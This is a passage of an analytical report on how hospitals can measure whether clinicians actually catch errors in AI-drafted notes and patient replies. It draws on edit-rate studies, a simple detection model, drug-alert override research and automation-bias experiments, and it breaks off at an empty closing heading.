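A hospital whose clinicians change a third of every AI draft can't tell whether that is a lot unless it knows how much they change drafts written by people. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital stays to meet a quality standard. They changed an average of 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the text written by physicians. Because they were instructed to improve the text, they may have edited more than a clinician would when signing notes at the end of a long day without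 such instructions.

Counting revisions per document gives even less detail, because the count doesn't show whether a revision corrected a dose or a spelling. In *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, a controlled trial, average revisions per document fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among physicians using AI and from 1.27 to 1.23 in the control group, but the trial could not confirm a difference between the groups.

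### What the edits were for

The UCI studies look more closely at the changes themselves. Guo and colleagues found 1,804 word-level changes in 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. They grouped these changes into 713 passages, each of which could fall into more than one category. Tests, procedures and other orders appeared in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3% and medication in 27.3%. Changes in certainty appeared in only 4.1%, and changes in politeness or rapport in 3.1%.

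Most edits in the sample concerned clinical content, and some replaced instructions that a pharmacist couldn't have followed. In one example from the codebook, "Keppra one pump BID" became "Keppra 500 mg BID" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and BID means twice a day). But every note in the sample had edits, so the study can't provide an edit rate. The coders also recorded what changed but not why, so a medication edit could have been a correction or just extra detail.

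Interviews help explain why clinicians edited the scribe's notes. In January and February 2026, Guo and colleagues spoke to 30 UCI clinicians, most of them frequent users of the scribe. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, but 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidence requirements. The same number wanted detail that suited their specialty, and 26 edited to make notes more professional or quicker to read.

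A neurosurgeon had to show that a patient had tried a certain number of weeks of physical therapy before an insurer would approve surgery. Another clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling lupus out, as legal protection. Edits made for these reasons change the content of the note, but they don't necessarily mean that the AI misreported the conversation. The numbers are counts of people who raised each reason, so they don't show how many edits were made for it. The interviewers had also shown people examples of common edits, which may have prompted some answers.

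Zhou and colleagues tested whether clinicians' edits make notes more cautious. Clinicians removed 6,990 hedging terms and added 10,381 in the sentences they replaced. Of the 6,568 sections where such edits could change the level of certainty, 3,440 became less certain and 2,516 more certain. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly".

The shift towards caution is real but modest, and its measurement is rough. The researchers' list of hedging terms included "or" and "if", which often don't express doubt. Their main comparison covered only replaced sentences, which were about an eighth of all the sentences that clinicians dropped, replaced or inserted. An edit rate that counted every added hedge as a corrected error would overstate how often the AI was wrong, though some of these edits restore doubt that the clinician had expressed aloud.

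Editing habits vary among clinicians at the same institution. Cho and colleagues grouped 207 UCI clinicians by how much the number of everyday health terms changed between draft and final note. Of these, 175 were moderate editors, 28 made far larger changes, and four had no change in any section. The three groups did not differ significantly by specialty, so personal style may matter more. However, the measure counts only terms from a dictionary, so even the four clinicians with no measured change could have corrected a dose.

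### Drafted replies to patients

AI systems also draft replies to messages that patients send through a hospital's website or app. The clinician can often ignore the draft and start from a blank page, so anyone measuring edits must decide whether to count an unused draft as edited.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in the Netherlands for 16 weeks. They answered 919 messages and started from the AI's draft in 529 cases. In 227 of those cases, or about a quarter of all replies, they kept more than 10% of the draft's text. A hospital that calculated its edit rate from the 529 alone would leave out the 390 drafts that clinicians did not use.

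One of the study's examples shows how a rewrite can obscure a change of substance. A patient who had recently had norovirus asked about a stool test. The draft suggested waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician's reply advised waiting four weeks, and added sympathy, good wishes and an explanation of possible further tests. A distance score would mostly reflect the friendlier wording, but the patient will probably act on the new waiting time.

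*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 on AI-drafted replies. Many of the studies used simulated or anonymised messages. In real pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used.

Researchers can also estimate how much editing drafts will need before anyone uses a system. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) compares an AI draft with a reply that an expert wrote to the same message. A language model matches the content of the two texts, and the method then counts what the clinician would keep, delete and add. The score is high only if most of the draft is usable and the draft contains most of what the expert wanted. This is useful for comparing products, but it assumes that the clinician will edit until she has the reply she would have written herself, and a busy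 reviewer may stop sooner.

Targets for editing AI-drafted messages tend to be about saving time. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Burdick, a physician working on a system that drafts such messages, guesses that a draft brings a substantial benefit only if doctors need to edit less than 30% of it. That threshold may be sensible for deciding whether to buy the software, but it would be a dangerous target for reviewers, because the easiest way to meet it is to stop correcting drafts.

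### What the logs leave out

Comparing an AI draft with the final text doesn't show whether anyone read the draft. Robert Wachter, who chairs UCSF's department of medicine, said in September 2026 that no technical check there confirms that a clinician has read a note. This affects many notes, because about 70% of the department's more than 3,000 physicians used an AI scribe, according to an April report in Medical Economics (2026).

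The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American organisation, also relies on sign-off. Its benchmark is that 100% of AI-generated notes should require clinician review, editing where needed and sign-off, which organisations verify through software settings and audit logs. It suggests keeping a "review-completed flag" for each visit, but a flag is no better evidence than a signature that the clinician read the note. The framework includes a measure of how much longer AI notes are than human ones, but no measure of how much clinicians edit them.

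Edit logs also don't show what the note should have said. If a draft and the signed note both leave out a patient's chest pain, the log shows no edit. Only the recording, the patient or the clinician's memory could reveal the omission. According to CHAI, some vendors delete the audio immediately while others keep it for about 90 days, and they keep transcripts for anything from seven days to indefinitely. Once both are deleted, the hospital can see that a clinician changed 40 mg to 10 mg but can no longer check which dose she and the patient discussed.

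Comparing the draft with the final version also doesn't show why someone made a change, and it doesn't always show who made it. A trainee might correct the dose before the senior doctor signs, and if the log lists only the signatory, the correction would be attributed to the wrong person. The hospital could capture some of this information by recording who made each change and what that person opened before signing, though a clinician who remembers the visit perfectly may have no reason to open the transcript.

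## What an edit rate can and cannot prove

Suppose the hospital counts only edits that change a note's content, and finds that clinicians made such edits to 12% of last month's 10,000 drafts. Some of those edits corrected a serious error, such as a wrong dose. Others changed drafts that had no serious error, perhaps to add a detail an insurer wants.

Let p be the draft error rate, the share of drafts that contain a serious error before review. Clinicians correct the error in a share H of those drafts, the detection rate, so corrected drafts make up pH of the total. The remaining drafts, 1 − p of the total, have no serious error, and clinicians edit a share F of them anyway. Adding the two groups gives the edit rate:

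E = pH + (1 − p)F

The edit rate is the share of all drafts in which reviewers correct an error, plus the share with no such error that they change anyway.

The hospital can calculate E from its logs, but p, H and F are unknown, and many combinations of them give the same E. If experts checked a sample of drafts, the hospital would have an estimate of p, but it would still have one equation with two unknowns, H and F.

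### The same 12% from careful and careless reviewers

If p is 5%, 500 of the month's drafts contain a serious error. If clinicians catch 90% of these, they correct 450 and let 50 through. The other 750 edits are to the 9,500 sound drafts, which makes F about 7.9%.

If clinicians instead catch only 20% of the errors, they correct 100 and let 400 through. For the total number of edited drafts to still be 1,200, they must also have changed 1,100 sound drafts, so F is about 11.6%. The hospital reports an edit rate of 12% in both cases, but the residual error rate, r = p(1 − H), is 0.5% in the first and 4% in the second.

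The two cases differ by less than four percentage points in F, and changing the screen reviewers use could produce a bigger difference. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. They edited 23.6% of the AI drafts when they typed changes straight into the text, and 35.4% when they had to tell the AI what to change. Of the 142 changes identified across both versions, only 27 corrected wrong or ambiguous content. Most of the others cut unneeded detail or added missing or local information.

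Real edit rates are easy to over-interpret. A June commentary in Medical Economics (2026) warns that an accurate tool tempts people to stop checking, and cites the 14.9% of notes that went unedited in Taylor's pilot. But the physicians who assessed drafts in that pilot had no quality concern about 68% of them. If those drafts were typical, every unedited note could have been a good draft. The 5.3% of drafts with a serious error could also all have gone unedited. The unedited share is therefore compatible with physicians correcting every serious error or none.

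### How little the rate moves when detection collapses

Suppose clinicians keep editing 7.9% of sound drafts but gradually stop catching errors, so that H falls from 90% to zero. The edit rate drops only from 12% to 7.5%, a decline that a manager who bought the software to save time might welcome. Clinicians still edit 750 drafts a month, but all 500 errors now reach the record.

The edit rate changes so little because only a small share of drafts contain errors. With p at 5%, a one-point change in H moves E by 0.05 points, while a one-point change in F moves it by 0.95 points, or 19 times as much. If F rose to 12.6% as H fell to zero, the edit rate would stay at 12%.

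The rarer the errors, the harder it is to tell from an edit rate whether reviewers catch them. If the most dangerous mistakes occur in 0.5% of drafts, catching all of them rather than none raises the edit rate by half a percentage point. Chance alone can move a monthly edit rate based on 10,000 notes by that much.

### What a low edit rate can prove

The number of edited sound drafts can't be negative, so pH can't be larger than E. Dividing by p gives an upper limit on the detection rate:

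H ≤ E/p

Suppose clinicians edit only 2% of drafts, with p still at 5%. They have edited 200 drafts, and 500 contained a serious error. Even without knowing the reason for any edit, the hospital can conclude that clinicians caught at most 40% of the errors, because the 200 edited drafts can include at most 200 of the 500 with errors. At least 300 wrong notes therefore entered the record.

If E is larger than p, the limit is above 100% and useless. For the hospital with an edit rate of 12%, the limit is 240%. A low edit rate combined with a known draft error rate can therefore show that oversight is failing, but a high edit rate can't show that it is working.

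The conclusion holds only if E and p cover the same kind of drafts from the same version of the software, and E includes every edit that would correct an error of the kind counted in p. If the comparison program ignores one-word dose changes, or the log omits corrections made after signing, clinicians may be catching more errors than the calculated limit.

The estimate of p also has a margin of error. Taylor's 5.3% comes from 19 notes out of 356, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 3.4% to 8.2%. A cautious hospital would use the low end. At an edit rate of 2%, clinicians could then be catching at most just under 60% of errors, rather than 40%. That still shows a serious problem, but a less severe one.

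A low edit rate means little if nobody knows p. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. They reported no significant time savings, which the researchers attribute to the physicians having to verify everything. Reviewers can check thoroughly and still change little if the drafts are good.

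The equation for E assumes that anyone who edits an erroneous draft corrects the error. In the earlier lisinopril example, however, one clinician added a flu vaccine to the note and left the wrong dose in place. Edits like that increase E without increasing H, so the limit holds even without this assumption.

Even a very high edit rate doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate. Suppose clinicians edited 98% of 10,000 drafts, 500 of which contained errors. Only 200 drafts would remain untouched, so the clinicians must have edited at least 300 of the erroneous ones. But they may have reworded those 300 without correcting any of the errors.

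One experiment found heavy editing without a clear benefit. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians oversaw an AI system that interviewed patients in simulated consultations and drafted the notes. They believed there was a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of instances. Independent evaluators compared the edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in measures such as the appropriateness of the diagnoses or management plans. Many of the edits only shortened the text. A small improvement could have gone undetected, but the amount of editing was a poor guide to its effect.

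### What signing time can prove

Signing times have the same limitation, because a very short one can rule out a full reading but a long one can't show that a reading took place.

*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates that reading 44,589 words of AI-drafted notes would take 3.1 hours, or about 240 words a minute. At that speed, a 600-word note takes two and a half minutes. A clinician who signs it ten seconds after opening it has had time to read about 40 words. Even someone who reads four times as fast would have read little more than a quarter of the note.

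The cut-off has to depend on the length of the note. The median draft in that emergency department had 168 words, which would take 42 seconds to read, so flagging every approval under two minutes would include many reviewers who had read carefully.

Long review times are as hard to interpret here as they would have been at Cigna, since a clinician may leave a note open while she takes a phone call. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The same average in the hospital's logs wouldn't show how much of that time clinicians spent reading.

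A clinician who approved a note in ten seconds in the evening might reasonably object that she had already read the draft before the patient left the room. The Australian guidance recommends reviewing notes then, so a hospital that timed only the signature would penalise good practice. It should count all the time the draft was on her screen. If the software doesn't record earlier viewings, a ten-second approval shows only that she didn't read the whole note as she signed it.

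The hospital can also compare totals. Forty 600-word notes take about 100 minutes to read. If a clinician had the drafts open for only 20 minutes all day, she can't have read all forty in full.

She might also say that she checked only the parts that matter, and ten seconds does allow a real check of a few fields. She could read forty words in that time, which may cover a short medicine list, and notice that the draft still lists the blood thinner. She couldn't also have read the history closely enough to see that it leaves out the chest pain. If the hospital's policy allows such a check, she has followed it, but the hospital shouldn't then tell a regulator that its clinicians review whole notes.

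### Why an edit rate falls

Taylor suggests tracking the shares of notes that physicians edit heavily or not at all, to spot changes in their vigilance early. A hospital would be right to investigate a sudden change, but a change in vigilance is only one possible cause. Suppose the edit rate falls from 12% to 9%. Any of the three unknowns could account for the whole drop:

| What changed | p | H | F | Edit rate | Errors let through per month |
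|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 90% | 7.9% | 12% | 50 |
| Better drafts | 1.3% | 90% | 7.9% | 9% | 13 |
| Weaker attention | 5% | 30% | 7.9% | 9% | 350 |
| Less stylistic editing | 5% | 90% | 4.7% | 9% | 50 |

In practice the causes are likely to overlap, because clinicians have more reason to trust drafts that have improved. If p and H fall together, the edit rate will drop further than it would from either change alone, and a supplier could present the entire drop as progress.

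The supplier could also lower the edit rate by training its system on the hospital's edits. Jeong and colleagues tested this on hospital discharge summaries, using simulated edits. Models trained on the raw edited text produced summaries closer to those clinicians had written, but they also added more content that the patient's records didn't support. The researchers largely avoided the problem by first filtering out edits that relied on outside information or reflected personal taste. A supplier that skipped this step might deliver drafts that need less rewording but contain more unsupported content, so the edit rate could fall while p rose.

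Clinicians' choices about when to use the scribe also affect the edit rate. Guo and colleagues found that some clinicians use AI drafts only for the sections of a note they consider reliable. If clinicians stop using the scribe where it performs badly, the remaining drafts will contain fewer errors, and the edit rate will fall even though neither the scribe nor anyone's attention has changed.

The hospital can rule out some explanations by counting only changes to doses. Hardly anyone changes 40 mg to 10 mg for style, so F is close to zero and E is roughly pH. If E then falls, either the software is getting more doses right or clinicians are catching fewer wrong ones.

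Separate edit rates for each section of the note may also help, since clinicians' habits vary more in some sections than in others. Cho and colleagues calculated how much each clinician typically changed the number of everyday health terms in a section. The middle half of clinicians spanned 35.6 terms in the patient's history but only 3.8 in the physical examination. A sudden change in edits to the examination section is therefore harder to explain as personal style, though it could still come from better drafts.

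### Noticing an error and acting on it

A clinician can fail to correct an error because she didn't notice it, or because she noticed it and left it in. Both lower H, but they need different remedies.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates a reviewer's sensitivity from her response bias with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well she can tell faulty output from sound output. Response bias is how readily she reports an error, given the evidence she perceives.

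*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) gives the standard formulas. The hit rate is the share of real signals that a person reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of cases without a signal in which she reports one.

Sensitivity: d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

Criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A person with a higher d′ is better at telling signals from noise, and a person with a higher c needs more evidence before reporting a signal.

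For a clinician reviewing drafts, the hit rate is H. F includes both edits for style and false alarms, which are "corrections" of something that was already right. To keep the example simple, suppose three clinicians never edit for style, so F equals their false alarm rate. As before, 5% of drafts have a serious error.

| Clinician | Errors corrected (H) | Sound drafts "corrected" (F) | d′ | c | Edit rate |
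|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptive and ready to act | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 19% |
| Perceptive but reluctant | 50% | 2% | 2 | 1 | 5% |
| Unable to tell good drafts from bad | 16% | 16% | 0 | 1 | 16% |

The reluctant clinician edits less than a third as many drafts as the one who is guessing, but catches about three times as many errors. A manager who used edit rates to decide which of them needed retraining would choose the wrong one.

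Sharma and colleagues describe an example of this reluctance in a surgeon who noticed that an AI draft told patients they could take a "head bath" one week after surgery. He would have said two weeks, but he left the draft alone because it was "not completely wrong". The log would show an unedited draft, just as it would if he had noticed nothing. Showing him the evidence more clearly wouldn't have helped, because he had already seen the difference.

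Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly separate monitoring from intervention. Whether people intervene depends partly on how much effort it takes. They also warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. A hospital that praises clinicians for signing notes fast may make them more reluctant to intervene, even if they can still spot errors.

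Benk and Miller's experiment suggests that AI recommendations can change how much evidence people require without changing their overall accuracy. They asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help, some saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying that the theme was present, so they made a different mix of errors. The experiment tested whether people could find a theme, not whether they could catch an AI's errors, so it doesn't show how well anyone would oversee a drafting system.

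Reviewers are sometimes right to be reluctant to intervene. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people deciding whether to accept an AI system's advice. A general tendency to accept the advice improves their results when the AI is more accurate than they are, but can worsen those results when it is less accurate. However, the model measures results by accuracy, which counts all mistakes equally. In the hospital, missing a fourfold overdose does far more harm than needlessly rewriting a sentence, so clinicians there should probably be readier to intervene than accuracy alone would suggest.

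### What happened with drug alerts

Hospitals have faced a similar problem with drug alerts for more than twenty years. Prescribing software warns a doctor when an order looks dangerous, for example because the patient has an allergy or weak kidneys. A doctor who goes ahead with the order overrides the alert. Override rates of 90% or more are common and seem to show that doctors ignore warnings. Researchers learned much more by judging whether each override was appropriate.

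*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. In one, doctors overrode 81% of allergy alerts for outpatients, and 94% of the overrides were appropriate. In another, they overrode 78.2% of alerts about kidney function, but only 29.4% of the overrides were appropriate. The override rates were almost the same, even though a much smaller share of the kidney overrides was appropriate.

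A higher override rate can accompany better decisions. In an intensive care study from the same review, clinicians overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, and 87.5% of those overrides were appropriate.

The 29.4% figure comes from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, in which researchers checked the medical records behind 289 overrides and judged 85 to be appropriate. Most of those 85 involved patients whose kidney function had dipped or fluctuated only temporarily. The researchers could not have learned this from the override log alone.

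Even when most overrides are appropriate, the rest may be dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* judged 68.2% of 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts to be appropriate. Of the others, 28.5% put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, and 21.5% at risk of serotonin syndrome, a drug reaction that can be fatal. The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so it may not be typical.

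A study of an emergency department in Seoul shows most clearly how an overall rate can hide missed dangers. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 alerts. Doctors overrode 92.9% of them, and reviewers judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses to be appropriate. However, only 28 of the alerts were clinically relevant, and doctors heeded just 13 of those. The rate of appropriate responses was high mainly because doctors ignored hundreds of irrelevant alerts. The study covered only alerts that doctors frequently overrode, so the proportions may not apply to all alerts.

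The Seoul researchers had also got the override rate wrong by relying on log data, which put it at 61.9% in an earlier study. When they read the medical records, they found that doctors often cancelled an order after an alert and then placed the same order again within 48 hours. The log had counted these cancellations as accepted alerts. The researchers say their choice of alerts and a change in the alert database may also explain part of the difference between the two studies' rates. A hospital that measures edits could make a similar mistake if a clinician corrects a draft and a later version of the software's text restores the error.

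False alarms can also train people to override. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians miss alerts that could prevent harm. But a high override rate doesn't prove such a habit. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that someone may override an alert because it duplicates another or because she knows of an exception. It advises managers to look at response times, later safety outcomes and the reasons for overrides as well as the override rate.

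The drug-alert researchers judged individual decisions. For AI-drafted notes, someone would have to check a sample of signed notes against what happened in the consultation, including unedited notes, which may contain missed errors. Experts won't always agree in their judgments. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, agreement scores between raters ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. In Seoul, the score for whether a doctor had responded appropriately was only 0.28.

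## How often reviewers catch AI errors in experiments

The detection rate, H, can't be calculated from the hospital's logs because nobody knows which drafts were wrong. In an experiment, researchers can count how many errors people catch because they either planted the errors or used questions with agreed answers. In most of these experiments, the errors are in advice rather than drafts, and a person catches one by giving the right answer even though the AI gave a wrong one.

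### Doctors given wrong advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw the answer given by CORA, a system built on the language model Llama-4 Scout, along with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. The researchers didn't plant any errors, because CORA made enough of its own, and the invitation to the study didn't mention errors.

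Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's help, and only one physician did worse. But when CORA gave a wrong answer, physicians who had started with the right one kept it in only 64.6% of cases. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range that sampling error allows, is 51% to 78%.

The 65% figure leaves out physicians who were already wrong before they saw CORA's answer. The study's counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Physicians had the right answer in 48 of those 92 before they saw CORA's answer and in 31 afterwards, or 34%. Which percentage better fits the hospital depends on what the clinician already knows. She usually knows which dose she discussed with her patient, so 65% is closer for a wrong dose. For a proposed diagnosis she is unsure about, 34% may be closer.

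Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the passages CORA cited supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. This raises doubts about the FDA's approach to decision support, which relies on clinicians being able to review the basis for a recommendation. These physicians could review the basis, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and it still often persuaded them of something false.

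The numbers are small, though, and the researchers didn't control how convincing the citations were. A physician who was already wavering may have judged a passage more generously. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the changes may have come from having a second look. Every physician had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which probably made wrong answers easier to resist, and the hospital's clinicians don't do this.

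*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

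Physicians who received faulty AI advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians with faulty advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, and the other group did so in 90.5%.

These averages include the three cases in which everyone received sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians offered wrong advice scored about 62% on the other three, or 54% using the adjusted difference. Both figures probably overstate how often they caught an error. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some right answers must have come from physicians who never saw the wrong advice.

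All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. That is far more than the AI Act's duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias seems to require, but wrong advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented a bigger drop. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) used the same mix of three faulty cases in six with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. They found that physicians scored higher when they saw cues about the advice's reliability.

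### Edits and missed errors side by side

A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues examined a situation closer to the hospital's: physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the researchers gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area a simulated inbox with 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians edited out each error before sending the reply.

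According to epocrates' summary, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and for each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with it adequately. The detection rate was therefore 25% to 35%.

So 11 to 13 physicians edited each erroneous draft, but at most seven fixed the error, and at least four sent an edited draft that still contained it. If a hospital knew which drafts were wrong and counted every edit to them as a catch, it would estimate a detection rate of 55% to 65%, about twice the real one. The limit from the previous section, H ≤ E/p, still holds, but the true rate is well below it.

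The study had only 20 physicians, so if six of them caught a particular error, sampling error alone would allow a true catch rate from about 15% to 52%. The patients were also invented, so the physicians couldn't draw on their memory of a consultation. They didn't seem to regard the drafts as risky, since 75% considered them safe and 80% agreed that they reduced their mental workload.

Based on simulation studies of AI scribes, *For the record* reports that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. In the inbox study, however, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This comparison comes from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a vendor's study of automated error checking that also collects published figures on human reviewers.

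Two other figures in that collection are higher. In one review study, clinicians who had the source document alongside found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists found between 42% and 92% of the missing words in text, with an average of 61.8%. A missing word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, so it is easier to spot than a well-written note's failure to mention the patient's chest pain. The 50.4% figure is therefore more relevant to the hospital. Going by that figure, a clinician might miss about half of what the draft left out, even with the transcript open.

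### Reviewers outside medicine

The largest experiment with planted errors used tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 people in the US through an online research platform. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each paired with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves, basing the wrong ones on mistakes that language models make. They scored answers for the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

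People caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Clinicians at the hospital might similarly catch most wrong doses but few diagnoses that go slightly beyond the evidence, and a single detection rate would hide that difference.

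Beck and colleagues also measured missed errors and needless corrections separately. They required half of the participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The extra work led people to reject fewer figures, so they missed more errors but made fewer needless corrections. In the previous section's terms, E, H and F all fell. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the researchers found no difference in a model that accounted for other factors.

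Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on each table, whether they judged it correctly or not. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy in a simple comparison, but people who took longer missed fewer errors once the researchers controlled for age, attitudes and other factors.

Two of the researchers' other predictions failed. Showing people three wrong figures at the start, instead of three right ones, didn't make them noticeably more careful later. Offering £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants didn't improve accuracy either, though a small chance of winning so little may not have motivated many people. Attitudes mattered more, as people who were favourable towards AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

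*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, involved 1,411 experienced professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI system. The researchers also held interviews and workshops.

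The professionals were just as likely to follow the AI's advice whether or not its designers had programmed it to be fair, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), so their review did little to filter out unfair advice. Fair advice reduced gender bias in their decisions but didn't eliminate it.

An earlier account from the EU Policy Lab (2024) says that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, so simple deference to a computer doesn't explain this result. People who ignore good and bad advice equally aren't over-relying on it, but they also aren't checking it. The task may also have been close to impossible for an individual reviewer, because a biased system will often recommend the same candidate as a fair one, and its bias becomes visible only across many decisions. The study therefore doesn't provide a detection rate for individual errors, but it gives a good reason not to rely on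 case-by-case review to catch discrimination.

### Earlier experiments and what followed

A 2023 mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues is probably the best-known experiment on automation bias with AI. The EDPS uses it to argue that automation influences human judgement. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and showed them a rating for each that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

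Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The right and wrong suggestions were on different mammograms, so these figures don't show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions if they had seen no suggestion.

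Two years earlier, a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants tested faulty machine-learning recommendations with and without explanations. Overall, recommendations didn't significantly improve the clinicians' choices, and wrong ones made those choices worse when accompanied by a short, easily understood explanation.

Later work has mostly supported that warning about explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. Chanda and colleagues cite another in which heatmaps on medical images made radiologists quicker to accept both right and wrong diagnoses. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made accurate decisions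 much more likely, while wrong recommendations pushed accuracy below what the professionals achieved alone.

### Experiments in which review worked

People working with AI often do better than people working without it, and several studies have found no sign that they became careless. *AI Consilium* reports that meta-analyses published in 2026 found that clinicians assisted by language models outperformed unassisted ones on several diagnostic measures, though results varied widely and many of the studies had a substantial risk of bias. It also cites trials in which doctors working with an AI didn't necessarily outperform the AI alone, so the doctors may not have added much to the AI's performance.

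In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether claims met each legal requirement for a default judgment, which is a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a claim. Reviewers who had an AI assistant with citations were 6.0% more accurate on average and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. The researchers found no evidence that recall, the share of relevant cases a reviewer identifies, had fallen. Citations evidently don't always mislead people, but an average over all cases can improve even if reviewers accept most of the AI's mistakes, as it did in Chanda and colleagues' study.

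The highest detection figure comes from speech recognition, an older technology. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If those are shares of notes, review removed such errors from about 88% of the notes that had them. Speech recognition software tends to produce odd words in the middle of a sentence, which are easier to notice than a fluent false statement. A professional transcriptionist, as well as the doctor, can review dictated notes.

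*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in routine care, found no over-reliance when it compared the notes of physicians whose patients had used a chatbot with those of other physicians. A program used to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance, and the notes didn't differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence that physicians weren't copying the chatbot's text wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught its errors, because the trial didn't include deliberately planted ones.

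### From the experiment to the clinic

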